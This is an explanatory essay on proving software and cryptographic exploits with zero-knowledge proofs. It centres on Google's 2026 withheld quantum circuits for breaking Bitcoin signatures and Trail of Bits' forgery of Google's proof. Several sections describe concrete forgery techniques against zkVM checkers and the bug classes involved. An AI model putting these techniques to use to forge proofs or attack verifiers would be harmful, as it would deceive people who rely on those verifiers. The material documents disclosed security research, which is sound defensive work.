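Someone who could forge digital signatures could take money from accounts all over Bitcoin and Ethereum, not just from one flawed smart contract. On 30 March 2026, researchers from Google Quantum AI, the University of California, Berkeley, the Ethereum Foundation and Stanford released new estimates of what a quantum computer would need to forge these signatures. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) put the requirements about ten times lower than the best earlier work. The researchers published zero-knowledge proofs about their quantum circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the attack, but kept the circuits themselves secret.

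Google's team notes that earlier work on such proofs seems to have covered only vulnerabilities that people had already reported. The proofs for Heartbleed and the Microcorruption locks fit that description. The team's own proof was for a new attack that it wanted to keep secret.

Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures use a public elliptic curve called secp256k1, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. A user picks a secret 256-bit number *k*, the private key, and adds together *k* copies of a fixed point G. The result, *k*G, is the public key. Calculating *k*G from *k* is quick, but no ordinary computer can feasibly get *k* back from *k*G. (Finding Alice's *a* in Schnorr's protocol is the same kind of problem.) In the 1990s the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer calculate *k* from *k*G.

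### Reasons for withholding

Google's team had previously published its quantum attacks in full, including those on RSA, another widely used cryptosystem. Babbush and colleagues now think a detailed blueprint could help attackers more than defenders. But publishing nothing is also risky, because people who overestimate what an attack requires may delay the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Publishing estimates without evidence could also do harm, because an unfounded estimate could damage the public confidence on which a cryptocurrency's value depends. A proof would let the team publish its estimates with evidence without revealing the method.

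Software makers usually get a few months to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and longer if the repair is hard. Repairing a blockchain is very hard because its users have to agree on a new signature scheme, and then each of them has to move their money. Some never will, and Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million vulnerable bitcoins are dormant, including coins whose owners have lost the keys.

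Gidney (2026), one of the paper's co-authors, recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* finding the improvement a year earlier and planning to publish it as usual, but meeting "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". Gidney thinks a code-breaking quantum computer within years is unlikely but gives it more than a 10 per cent chance, which is enough to worry anyone responsible for security. The proofs were a compromise, and Gidney, who had always wanted to publish one, was easy to persuade.

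Babbush and Neven (2026) report in Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that the company also consulted the US government, and they urge other research teams to adopt the same kind of disclosure.

### Quantum circuits that an ordinary computer can test

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit, and it can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1. Physical qubits are error-prone, so designers group hundreds of them into one reliable logical qubit. The number of logical qubits largely determines how big a machine the attack needs.

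The running time depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates, operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1. They are much harder to carry out on quantum hardware than simpler gates. Trail of Bits gives an example, adapted from Google's, that adds 1 to a three-bit number stored in q2, q1 and q0:

```
CCX q0 q1 q2    (Toffoli: flip q2 if q0 and q1 are both 1)
CX  q0 q1       (flip q1 if q0 is 1)
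X   q0          (flip q0)
```

If the qubits start as 101 (five in binary), the first gate does nothing because q1 is 0. The second flips q1 and the third flips q0, which gives 110 (six).

Each of these gates turns one string of bits into another. A quantum computer can apply them to a superposition of a vast number of strings, and Shor's method later makes those strings interfere to reveal the key. An ordinary computer can't reproduce all that. But adding two points on the curve involves no interference, so an ordinary computer can pick one input, follow it through the gates and check the answer.

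A quantum circuit has to clear away temporary results, because leftovers would spoil the interference, but its gates are reversible and can't erase a bit. The traditional solution is to run the calculation backwards, which roughly doubles the number of gates. Google's quantum circuits instead measure the temporary qubit in a way that erases its value and gives a random result. Only half the time, this adds a minus sign to every string for which the qubit held a 1, and extra gates have to correct the signs. This method usually takes somewhat fewer gates than running the calculation backwards, and sometimes far fewer.

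For a single input, the simulator needs to track only the bits and one sign. It uses pseudo-random numbers in place of the measurement results. Babbush and colleagues call quantum circuits restricted to these operations "kickmix" circuits.

### The two statements

The team proved one statement about each of two quantum circuits, one designed to use few qubits and the other to use few Toffoli gates. Each statement is that the team has a quantum circuit with a particular published hash, that it stays within these limits, and that it adds points on secp256k1 correctly in every test:

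| | Low-qubit version | Low-gate version |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 |
| Tests | 9,024 | 9,024 |

The Toffoli figures also count CCZ, a closely related gate. Some gates run only after certain measurement results, so the figures are limits on the average number executed per test.

The witness is the quantum circuit, the program P is a simulator, and the predicate requires the circuit to give correct answers within the limits. In the door program, running P on the witness opened the door, but Google's simulator only checks one component of an attack. Nobody can yet carry out that attack, because no existing quantum computer is large enough.

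The published limits matter more here than in the earlier proofs. Researchers already knew how to add points on a quantum computer, and the discovery was how few qubits and gates this takes, so they would have learned almost nothing new from a proof without the limits.

### Hashing, testing and proving

The simulator is an ordinary Rust program, compiled to run inside the SP1 zkVM. It does four things:

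1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the secret quantum circuit and outputs it along with the limits.
2. It feeds the quantum circuit's bytes into SHAKE256, a hash function that can produce as much output as necessary, and uses the output to choose the test points. Each point is G multiplied by a random-looking 256-bit number.
3. It simulates the quantum circuit on all 9,024 tests and compares the results with ordinary point addition.
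4. It checks the qubits and gates against the limits.

If any check fails, the program stops with an error instead of completing the run that the proof has to cover.

Running 9,024 tests of 17 million operations each would mean simulating about 153 billion operations. Babbush and colleagues describe the run as taking only billions of processor cycles, so the simulator must handle many tests at once. It probably packs the same qubit from 64 tests into one 64-bit word and updates them together, since the zkVM was simulating a 64-bit processor and 9,024 equals 141 × 64. That would reduce the work to about 2.4 billion updates.

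SP1 proved the run in shards of roughly four million instructions. Its STARKs aren't zero-knowledge, so the team wrapped the last one in a Groth16 proof to keep the quantum circuit secret.

### What 9,024 tests can show

Suppose a quantum circuit gives the wrong answer on a fraction *e* of all inputs. A random test misses the problem with probability 1 − *e*, so the chance of passing every test is (1 − *e*)^9024. If *e* is 1 per cent, this is

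> 0.99^9024 ≈ 2^−130

A quantum circuit that is wrong more often has an even smaller chance.

A hash of the prover's own secret determines the tests, so a cheat could try grinding, which means adding two gates that cancel each other out, getting a completely different set of tests and trying again. With an error rate of 1 per cent, even 2^50 attempts would have only about a 2^−80 chance of success, assuming the hash function behaves like a random function.

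The tests can miss rarer errors. A quantum circuit that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes about once in 8,300 attempts, so a cheat could easily get it through by trying repeatedly. One that is wrong on one input in ten thousand passes 41 per cent of the time, even without cheating. The tests therefore support the claim that the quantum circuit is right on at least 99 per cent of inputs, but not that it is always right.

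Babbush and colleagues explain that 99 per cent is enough because Shor's method tolerates some errors. If 1 per cent of the points in a superposition are wrong, the method fails at most 1 per cent of the time. But a full attack performs 28 point additions in a row. Symbolic Software, a company that advises clients on cryptography, objects in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that Babbush and colleagues don't analyze how errors build up across all 28.

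A rough calculation suggests this gap isn't serious. If each addition independently spoiled 1 per cent of the superposition, about 75 per cent would survive all 28. An attacker could repeat a failed run, unless the theft had to happen within a few minutes.

### From point addition to a stolen key

The proofs cover only point addition. The requirements for the whole attack follow from a formula that was not checked in the zkVM, though anyone can check it.

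Shor's method needs 512 point additions to find a 256-bit key, each of which depends on one qubit. A standard shortcut handles 16 at a time by looking up their combined result in a precomputed table of 2^16 points. This leaves 32 additions. A direct lookup replaces the first, and extra work on an ordinary computer makes the last three unnecessary, so 28 remain. Each comes with three table lookups, which take about 2^16 Toffoli gates apiece:

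> total Toffoli gates = (gates per point addition + 3 × 2^16) × 28

This gives (2,700,000 + 196,608) × 28, or about 81 million, for the low-qubit version and about 64 million for the low-gate version. The paper's headline limits are 90 million and 70 million, which leaves some room for minor steps. Selecting an entry from the table takes another 16 qubits, bringing the totals to 1,191 and 1,441, within the headline limits of 1,200 and 1,450.

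The group size is a compromise between table size and gate count. With groups of 8, the tables would be tiny, but the low-qubit version would need 60 additions and about 162 million Toffoli gates.

Earlier designs used few qubits or few gates, but not both. The published design with the fewest qubits used 1,100, slightly fewer than Google's, but needed more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. The one with the fewest gates used about 200 million, but needed more than twice as many qubits as the first.

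Symbolic Software is right that the proofs don't cover the rest of Shor's method. But it also lists modular inversion, a kind of division, among the steps where an error could go undetected. That appears to be a mistake, because inversion is part of point addition, and usually the part that takes the most computation, according to Trail of Bits. Frequent errors in inversion would have made the tests fail. The unproved steps are mostly standard ones that other papers have described in detail.

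The hardware forecasts are much less certain. Babbush and colleagues estimate that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. They assume a flat chip on which each qubit connects to four neighbours and fails about once in a thousand operations. Google's Willow processor has 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. Small machines have reached the assumed error rate, but Symbolic Software points out that nobody has shown it can be maintained across hundreds of thousands of qubits.

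The time estimate also depends on assumptions about the hardware. If the control system takes 10 microseconds to react and each Toffoli gate takes 50 per cent longer than that, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million about 23. An attacker could do half the work before knowing which key to attack, leaving about 9 or 12 minutes of work once the key is known. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might have time to work out the sender's key and redirect the money. The zero-knowledge proofs support the gate counts but not the 10-microsecond reaction time.

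A large enough quantum computer could also forge a Groth16 proof. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge the irony and reply that no such computer exists yet. A proof published in 2026 can therefore remain credible after such computers arrive, provided there is a reliable record of when it appeared, but a Groth16 proof published after that would be much weaker evidence.

### The first reactions

Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who also runs a quantum computing company, called the tenfold improvement "hugely significant" in Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026). A Caltech group had released a design for a smaller code-breaking machine at the same time as Google's result. Ostrovsky (2026) reported in TIME that Bas Westerbaan of the internet company Cloudflare described the news from both groups as "a real shock".

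The secrecy was more controversial. The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson had never seen a new mathematical result announced this way. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he doubted that secrecy would help much, because other groups might soon find a smaller quantum circuit once they knew that one existed. The decision reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and didn't publish the answer. But the security experts he most respected rejected the comparison. They said that they had decades of experience with such decisions and that "the answer is that you publish".

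Readers of Aaronson's blog raised other objections. Some suspected marketing, and one argued that Russia and China could easily reproduce the work, so hiding it protected nobody. Another, Danylo Yakymenko, complained that nobody could tell whether the published hash belonged to the quantum circuit Google described. Gidney replied that the proof shows that it does, because the program hashes the same circuit it tests, and Yakymenko withdrew the objection.

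Another commenter recalled that Robert Hooke published his law of springs in the 1600s as an anagram and revealed the solution two years later. The anagram was closer to a hash commitment than to a zero-knowledge proof, because nobody could check the law until he revealed it.

Symbolic Software accepted the proofs as sound evidence for point addition and advised its clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography. Clients will have spent money on larger keys and more complicated software if the advice is premature, but attackers could forge signatures and decrypt data they stored years earlier if it comes too late.

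But Symbolic Software worried about the precedent. Cryptographers can usually study a published attack, correct it and improve it. With Google's proofs, they could only confirm a claim that Google had chosen and worded. The company considered Google's team very credible, but pointed out that less credible groups could follow Google's example. It asked independent teams to try to reproduce the estimates from public research.

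Trail of Bits hadn't seen the quantum circuits, so it declined to judge whether the secrecy was justified. It argued that a proof can show how urgent a repair is but can't replace eventual publication, since defenders also use the technical details. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from building on the work. But Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for making the proofs, and Trail of Bits used them to find bugs that let it forge a better result than Google's. Babbush and colleagues issued a corrected version on 15 April.

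Gidney writes that the team hadn't expected the secret to last the year. A French researcher published quantum circuits with similar requirements two months later. In September, Bischoff reported in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that some experts were asking whether companies with secrets to protect would make this kind of publication normal.

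## Forged proofs and flaws in the proving software

In April 2026, about two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that beat Google's on every figure. The proof passed Google's original verifier, but the quantum circuit it described can't exist. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found two flaws in the simulator that Google ran inside the zkVM.

| | Google, low-gate | Google, low-qubit | Forgery |
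|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

A quantum circuit without Toffoli gates can't compute whether two qubits are both 1, so an expert would have recognised the claimed count of zero as impossible. But Ryan could have claimed any number of gates, and a forger who claimed 2 million would have looked like another research group with a slightly better design.

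### Gates that the simulator didn't count

Ryan attacked Google's program rather than the cryptography. Anyone could run the program on their own secret input, so Ryan looked for one that would make it report the wrong totals.

The input is a long list of operations, each with a type number from 0 to 17. Google's program loaded the list with a function that skips the usual validity checks, presumably to save zkVM cycles. It therefore also accepted numbers above 17.

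For each operation, the simulator first updates a gate counter and then carries out the operation. The compiler had turned each step into a jump table, a list of addresses of the code for each operation type. A type number above 17 makes the processor read past the end of the first table, and the right number makes it read an address from the second. The processor then jumps straight to the code that carries out a Toffoli gate, skipping the code that counts it.

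The source code doesn't show this behaviour. Rust doesn't define what happens after such a number gets in, so Ryan had to disassemble the compiled program to calculate where each jump would land. The first test, on a quantum circuit that adds 64-bit numbers, worked immediately.

### A gate that erases its own input

Ryan could now use any number of Toffoli gates without adding to the gate count, but still needed a quantum circuit that added points correctly. This was difficult because quantum gates have to be reversible and the circuit has to clear away its temporary results, but the second flaw removed both difficulties.

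Google's simulator didn't check that a Toffoli gate's three qubits were different. If all three are the same qubit *q*, the gate flips *q* whenever *q* is 1:

> q XOR (q AND q) = 0

The result is 0 whether *q* started as 0 or 1, so the gate has erased a bit, which no real quantum gate can do. With this gate, Ryan could clear temporary results instantly and build ordinary logic gates, which turned the task into conventional programming.

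The first working version used 1,288 qubits, 113 more than Google's low-qubit version. Ryan got below Google's figure by improving modular inversion, in which some numbers shrink while others grow, so they can share the same space. The final version executed 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, more than twice Google's higher limit, and the simulator counted none of them. Generating the proof took about four hours on four NVIDIA H100 graphics processors, according to Trail of Bits' *PoC for breaking Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*.

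### The repair

SP1 and Groth16 worked as designed. They correctly proved that Google's program had run on a secret input and finished without an error. The program's checks were at fault, so no improvement to the cryptography would have caught the forgery.

Google fixed the program and issued new proofs. The verification key is a fingerprint of the program, so it changed too. The forgery still passes verification with the old key. Babbush and colleagues also changed how the program hashes the secret quantum circuits, which gave the circuits new hashes. They write that the circuits are unchanged, but an outsider can't confirm this by comparing the old and new hashes.

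The flaws could have let a forger produce proofs like Google's first ones without discovering anything, but they didn't make Google's claim false. Trail of Bits later built genuine, reversible quantum circuits that draw on the French design published in June. One of these circuits, which anyone can inspect, needs 1,169 qubits and about 2.09 million Toffoli gates, according to Trail of Bits' *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1*. Both figures are within Google's limits.

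### Bugs in the zkVMs themselves

Google's mistakes affected one program. A soundness bug in a zkVM can affect every program that runs on it.

LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes two such bugs in version 3.4.0 of SP1. An SP1 program publishes its public output at the end of its run. An attacker could alter the prover to stop the program before it had done anything, fill in any output, discard the second of the two shards and label the first a complete run. SP1 lacked the checks to detect this. The researchers used the method to forge proofs that 42 is prime and that they knew the private key to the first address of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous inventor.

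This attack leaves the target program unchanged, so a cheat could also have used it to "prove" a break-in to the door program. The forged proof would have failed Groth16 wrapping, because a later stage made one of the missing checks, but SP1's ordinary verifier also accepted unwrapped proofs. Succinct, SP1's developer, patched the bugs before they became public. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports criticism of how openly Succinct handled them.

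SP1 has had other soundness bugs since. In April 2026, GitHub's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) warned that versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 could accept a combined proof built from a shard proof that the normal verifier would reject. Nobody had turned this flaw into a full forgery. It is unclear whether Google's proofs used one of these versions.

The six systems that OtterSec broke (Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64) each left some values out of the hash that generates the verifier's challenges. Suppose a verifier accepts two public values *a* and *b* if 3*a* + 5*b* = 31, where the 3 and the 5 come from the hash. The honest values are *a* = 2 and *b* = 5. If the hash doesn't cover them, a cheat can set *a* to 7 without changing the 3 or the 5, then solve for *b* and get 2. OtterSec used this kind of algebra to forge a proof of a counterexample to Fermat's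 Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s.

Each fix took one or two lines of code. OtterSec gives several reasons why so many teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol and leave the hashing to programmers, and each part of a zkVM may rely on another part to do it. Developers also want to hash as little as possible because hashing slows the system down. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because they run an honest prover.

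Two research teams have therefore built tools that imitate dishonest provers. Arguzz, by Hochrainer and colleagues, found three soundness bugs and eight completeness bugs across RISC Zero, Nexus and Jolt. A completeness bug prevents an honest prover from proving something true. One soundness bug, whose fix changed 43 files, let a prover make an instruction read the wrong register. As a result, RISC Zero's verifier accepted a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves no remainder.

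The newer tool, BEAK, directs its tampering at the corner cases where Wen and colleagues expect the equations to be wrong. In 2026 they reported 14 previously unknown bugs: six in Pico, five in OpenVM, two in Nexus and one in RISC Zero. Some let a prover forge proofs, and others only caused crashes. The same mistake, letting a program overwrite a register that must always contain zero, occurred independently in three of the systems.

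BEAK found no new bugs in SP1, but this isn't very reassuring. In a test on 37 known bugs, it found 25 overall but only two of the nine in SP1. Many of the bugs it missed require changing several values at once, which a determined human forger would do.

### Exploits that a zkVM can't prove

Completeness bugs may matter more for exploits than for other programs. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* presents a tool that runs the same program on several zkVMs and a reference simulator and looks for differences in the results. The tool found seven completeness and execution bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM, none of which would let a dishonest prover forge a proof.

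Several of the bugs involve jumps to unusual addresses. Pico, for example, can't prove a valid jump instruction whose calculated target is an odd number, although the RISC-V specification defines what should happen. Compilers seldom produce such jumps, but an attacker who has overwritten an address in memory may well cause one. A finder with a genuine exploit could therefore be unable to prove it.

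SP1, Pico and OpenVM also continued running after some jumps that should have stopped the program. A finder testing an exploit might therefore see it succeed on the zkVM even though it would fail on a real processor. In the cases zkSecurity examined, either proving then failed or the verifier rejected the proof.

### A skilled prover with a hidden input

Someone who offers a proof of an exploit claims they can make software misbehave by giving it unexpected input. The checking program is also software, and the prover chooses its input. Ryan described the forgery as turning "a quantum computing problem into an application security problem". Most people who can write a genuine exploit have at least some of the skills needed to attack the checker.

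If the target runs directly in the same memory as the checking code, the exploit may accidentally overwrite the checker's data. Suppose someone compiles the door program together with a checker, and the compiler places the checker's verdict, initially "false", directly after `admin` in memory. An input whose ninth byte is zero and whose tenth is A leaves the door shut but changes the verdict to "true". The prover would then have a valid proof of a break-in that never happened. An emulator that keeps the target's memory separate prevents this, but simulating each instruction takes more zkVM cycles.

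Zero-knowledge also hides evidence of forgery. After an ordinary break-in, investigators can look for the malicious input, but a verifier who receives a forged proof sees only a proof that passes verification. Wen and colleagues therefore call forgeries "invisible by construction". If a rollup's transactions are public, anyone can rerun them and notice a false result, but a verifier cannot rerun an exploit that the finder keeps secret.

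The cryptocurrency Zcash used zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments in its Orchard system. From May 2022 until June 2026, an error in Orchard's circuit would have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins. The security researcher Taylor Hornby found the error with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the day after that model's release, and wrote a working attack in a test environment, according to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026). Wilcox, McGee and Hornby think it unlikely that anyone exploited the error earlier, mainly because few people had the skill and opportunity. But cryptography alone can't show whether anyone did, because the payments are private.

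### What would have caught the forgery

Ryan was able to find the flaws because Google published the code, but publication also lets forgers look for flaws. Independent experts should therefore attack the checker before anyone relies on a proof. For a bug bounty, the vendor could publish the checker with the rules and pay for attacks on it.

Google's program could have stopped the uncounted gates by checking each operation's type once, while loading the list. That would have added 17 million small checks to the roughly 2.4 billion updates that the simulation probably took, increasing the work by about 1 per cent or less. Memory-safe code wouldn't have prevented the second flaw, because using the same qubit three times is safe for the computer's memory. Preventing it required someone to know that quantum gates don't allow this.

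Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that code meets a specification, can rule out whole classes of bugs. Succinct and the engineering company Nethermind verified the core instructions of SP1 Hypercube, a newer version, against the RISC-V specification. According to zkSecurity, the verification covered soundness but not completeness, and an odd-numbered jump target later caused a failure that it hadn't ruled out. Verifying SP1's instructions wouldn't have exposed Google's mistakes, because SP1 executed the faulty simulator correctly. The simulator would also have needed verification, against a specification requiring that every Toffoli gate be counted and that the qubits within each gate be different.

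A machine-checked proof may be feasible for a small, stable checker. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports that after the Orchard bug, Zcash opened a replacement pool with a machine-checked proof that nobody can create coins from nothing. The proof contains more than 2,700 theorems and depends on stated cryptographic assumptions. This would be harder for a general bounty program, because each new target could need a new predicate and a new specification.

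Another option is to require proofs from two zkVMs, so that a forger would need a bug in each. The rollup Taiko has deployed verifiers for both SP1 and RISC Zero, according to *Native proof verification*. But different teams often make the same mistakes, as OtterSec's six systems and the three faulty zero registers show. Axiom reports that its AI auditor found a forgery bug shared by two verifiers for the same system, stwo-cairo. Two zkVMs running Google's simulator would also have shared the simulator's second flaw. Its first flaw depended on how one compiler arranged jump tables, so a version compiled differently might have resisted it. A second checker, written independently from the same specification, would have offered much better protection.

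The most reliable remedy is to release the witness eventually. Anyone with Google's quantum circuits could hash them, run the tests on an ordinary computer and count the gates, without relying on a zkVM. For a software exploit, the release can follow the patch. Trail of Bits describes a 30-day wait between a patch and full publication as current best practice. If payment is in escrow, the escrow agent can run the exploit before releasing the money, though the agent then has to be competent as well as honest.

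### Trust in different people

Ryan argues that zero-knowledge systems "redistribute" trust rather than remove the need for it. Because Google gave a proof of its claim, people judging the claim rely on a programming language, a compiler, a proof system and the experts who understand them, instead of on quantum computing experts.

Those experts may not understand the claim. A physicist could immediately tell that zero Toffoli gates is impossible but would be unlikely to find a faulty jump table in a compiled program. Ryan found the jump table but struggled to write a proper quantum circuit. Someone can run the verifier without knowing either field, but checking a proof like Google's requires expertise in both.

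Still, Google's readers were better off with the proof than with Google's word alone, because they could test the published code. Ryan found its flaws within about two weeks. When a finder keeps the checking program private, outsiders can't test it, however sound the cryptography is.

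## What a valid proof still gives away

A valid proof of an exploit can still help an attacker. Zero knowledge hides the witness, but everyone who checks the proof has to know the statement, which names the target and defines what counts as a successful attack.

The step bound is the easiest leak to measure. In the door program, an input of *n* characters takes 2*n* + 4 steps to print "door open". A finder who publishes T = 30 reveals that the input has at most 13 characters, and T = 23 would lower that limit to nine. An attacker who saw a limit of nine and knew that the buffer holds eight characters would need little else to find the exploit.

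The software proofs made other details public too:

| Public detail | Example | What an attacker can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Target and version | OpenSSL 1.0.1f | The flaw is in that release |
| Class of bug | An invalid memory access in FFmpeg | Other kinds of mistake aren't worth looking for |
| Step bound | 79,000 steps for FFmpeg | Code that takes longer to reach isn't involved |
| Which inputs are secret | A public login to OpenSSL, then a secret request | The attack is in the second request |
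| Language features | A C++ program with traps in place of exceptions | The attack doesn't throw an exception |

Some of these details reveal more than they seem to. Heartbleed affected OpenSSL 1.0.1 through 1.0.1f, but not the older 1.0.0 series. A finder who listed the affected versions would have directed attackers to what was new in 1.0.1, including heartbeats. The labels in Cheesecloth's test for leaks survive only exact copying, so a valid proof also shows that the server sends the password out unchanged. Cuéllar and colleagues acknowledge that their statement reveals which types of instruction carry the leak, and in Heartbleed the faulty code is a single call to a standard copying function.

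In 2023, Cuéllar and colleagues called for a formal framework to analyse how much such statements reveal, but left it to future work. None of the exploit proofs from SIEVE, the smart-contract developers or Google seems to have come with one. Babbush and colleagues did list two facts that Google's statement revealed: the hidden quantum circuit applies ordinary reversible arithmetic to a superposition, and the attack handles point additions in groups. They considered neither surprising, because recent work on the problem had done the same.

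A theory could measure the leak in bits. A statement that narrows 1,000 equally likely places for a bug down to 10 gives away log₂(1000/10), or about 6.6 bits. In practice the places aren't equally likely, so the theory would also need to account for what a skilled attacker already suspects.

### Ways to reveal less

A finder can hide the length of a run by padding it with idle steps and publishing a larger T. The proving work grows roughly in proportion to T. Rounding T up to the next power of two at most doubles it. For the FFmpeg run, T would go from 79,000 to 131,072, and the proof would take about two-thirds longer. Hiding the length completely takes far more work. Padding the GRIT run to the length of the OpenSSL run would make it 260 times as long, so a proof that takes a few minutes would take many hours.

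Making more of the input secret hides which part matters, but the two parties can then skip less of the program's run. In the OpenSSL proof, this would have raised the number of steps to prove from 1.3 million to as many as 25 million.

Keeping the program's execution path private also takes work. Cuéllar and colleagues point out that a verifier who saw which instruction ran at each step could easily find the vulnerable code. The vRAM system owed much of its speed to publishing how often each type of instruction runs, which gives a rough idea of how much speed is lost by hiding the path. Cheesecloth recovers part of that speed without revealing the path by using small circuits for fixed stretches of code.

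Another option is to prove that at least one of several programs has a flaw, as Heath and Kolesnikov did with short C snippets. Cuéllar and colleagues think the method could cover many more snippets, but both parties have to compute for all of them. A list of ten programs hides at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and it hides nothing if attackers already know that nine of them are sound. The proof is also less useful to a vendor, who can't tell which product to repair.

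A broader predicate could accept either an invalid memory access or a leaked password, so the verifier wouldn't learn which had happened. But the circuit would have to check for both, and the vendor would find it harder to judge how urgent the repair was. It is probably better for the predicate to describe the harm instead of the mistake. In the Microcorruption exercises, "the lock opened" covers a buffer overflow, a format string attack and a password left in the binary, without revealing which one opened it.

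Google could hardly have used any of these remedies, because its published limits on qubits and gates were themselves the discovery. Looser limits would have revealed less, but they would also have made the result less impressive and the warning weaker.

### The French reconstruction

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had already drawn some conclusions from those limits in April. The 1,175 qubits can hold about 4.6 numbers of 256 bits each. Earlier quantum circuits for modular inversion kept an extra qubit for each of about 512 steps so that they could run backwards. Ryan reasoned that a circuit of that type would have to avoid these extra qubits to match Google's figures.

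On 1 June 2026, about two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria released a complete design and its code. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives these figures for point addition on Bitcoin's curve:

| | Google | Schrottenloher |
|---|---|---|
| Low-qubit version: qubits | 1,175 | 1,192 |
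| Low-qubit version: Toffoli gates | 2.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Low-gate version: qubits | 1,425 | 1,446 |
| Low-gate version: Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's versions need about 1.5 per cent more qubits and about 11 per cent fewer Toffoli gates, though the abstract gives the gate saving as 6.5 to 10 per cent. Under Google's formula for the whole attack, they need about 72 million and 58 million gates, compared with 81 million and 64 million. The circuits gave correct answers on 10,000 random inputs, but the simulation replaced exact arithmetic blocks with ordinary functions instead of following every gate.

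Most of the work in point addition goes into multiplying or dividing one number by another modulo a prime without leaving temporary results behind. Division uses the extended Euclidean algorithm, which shrinks one pair of numbers step by step and updates a second pair to produce the answer. Schrottenloher's circuit handles the pairs one after the other. It shrinks the first pair, recording the choice it makes at each step, and then replays the record on the second pair. Finally, it runs the shrinking steps backwards to erase the record.

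To multiply 2 by 3 modulo 7, for example, the circuit starts with the pair (7, 3). At each step, if the second number is odd, the circuit subtracts the first from it, swapping the two beforehand if the result would be negative. It then halves the second number. The pair becomes (3, 2), (3, 1), (1, 1) and then (1, 0). The replay starts with (2, 0) and goes through the recorded choices in reverse order, doubling instead of halving and adding instead of subtracting. This gives (2, 2), (6, 2), (6, 4) and finally (0, 6), where the second number is the answer.

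The record is small because three steps allow only 27 combinations of choices, which fit into five bits. For *n*-bit numbers, it takes about 2.36*n* qubits. The second pair takes another 2*n*, for a total of about 4.36*n* plus some padding. Google had published a figure of about 4.5*n* for its own design. The 250-qubit gap between Google's two versions was another clue. According to Schrottenloher, the low-gate version uses about *n* extra qubits for faster addition. With *n* = 256, that roughly matches Google's gap and the 254-qubit gap between Schrottenloher's own two versions.

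The method of recording and replaying came from Google, where Tanuj Khattar, Craig Gidney and several other members of the team had described it in an October 2025 paper about a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher took the overall plan of the attack from Google's announcement and earlier work, and added new shortcuts for modular arithmetic. Gidney confirmed the same day that the key ideas matched the team's own, and wrote that anyone could have found them by reading its earlier papers. In Gidney's words, "to keep one secret, you have to keep another", because different quantum circuits share adders, multipliers and other components.

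### Gidney's case for publishing openly

Gidney had enjoyed the experiment but now thought that "the benefits are negligible, and the costs are many". He reasoned that a proof attracts attention, helps others by revealing that a solution exists, and shows criminals or governments whom to pressure for the secret.

There is good evidence that publishing such a proof draws attention to the problem. Gidney estimated that publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a quantum computing problem by a hundred, and mentioned a point-addition contest that people were setting up because of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest of this kind, which opened on 30 May and tested entries by Google's method. In eight weeks, more than 100 participants and their AI agents produced over 400 accepted improvements.

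By 26 July, the best entry used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The contest simplified the task by treating one of the two points as ordinary data, but Long and colleagues also built a version for the full attack. It needs 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, fewer than either of Google's versions, and was right on 99.8 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. Contestants also added operations that cancel out to search for favourable tests, the grinding that Google's method permits. Passing the contest's 9,024 tests is therefore weaker evidence than doing well on the 100,000 random inputs.

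The improvements continued, and a November 2026 paper, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, cites a design that needs 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates for the whole attack, less than half as many as Google's low-gate version. But the contest can't explain the reconstruction, because it opened only two days before Schrottenloher's paper appeared.

Schrottenloher might well have worked on the problem without Google's announcement. Schrottenloher and two colleagues had already produced the earlier design with the fewest qubits, about 1,100. Luo, Yang and colleagues also released a design on 2 April, in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026). That was only days after Google's announcement, so they must have done most of the work before it.

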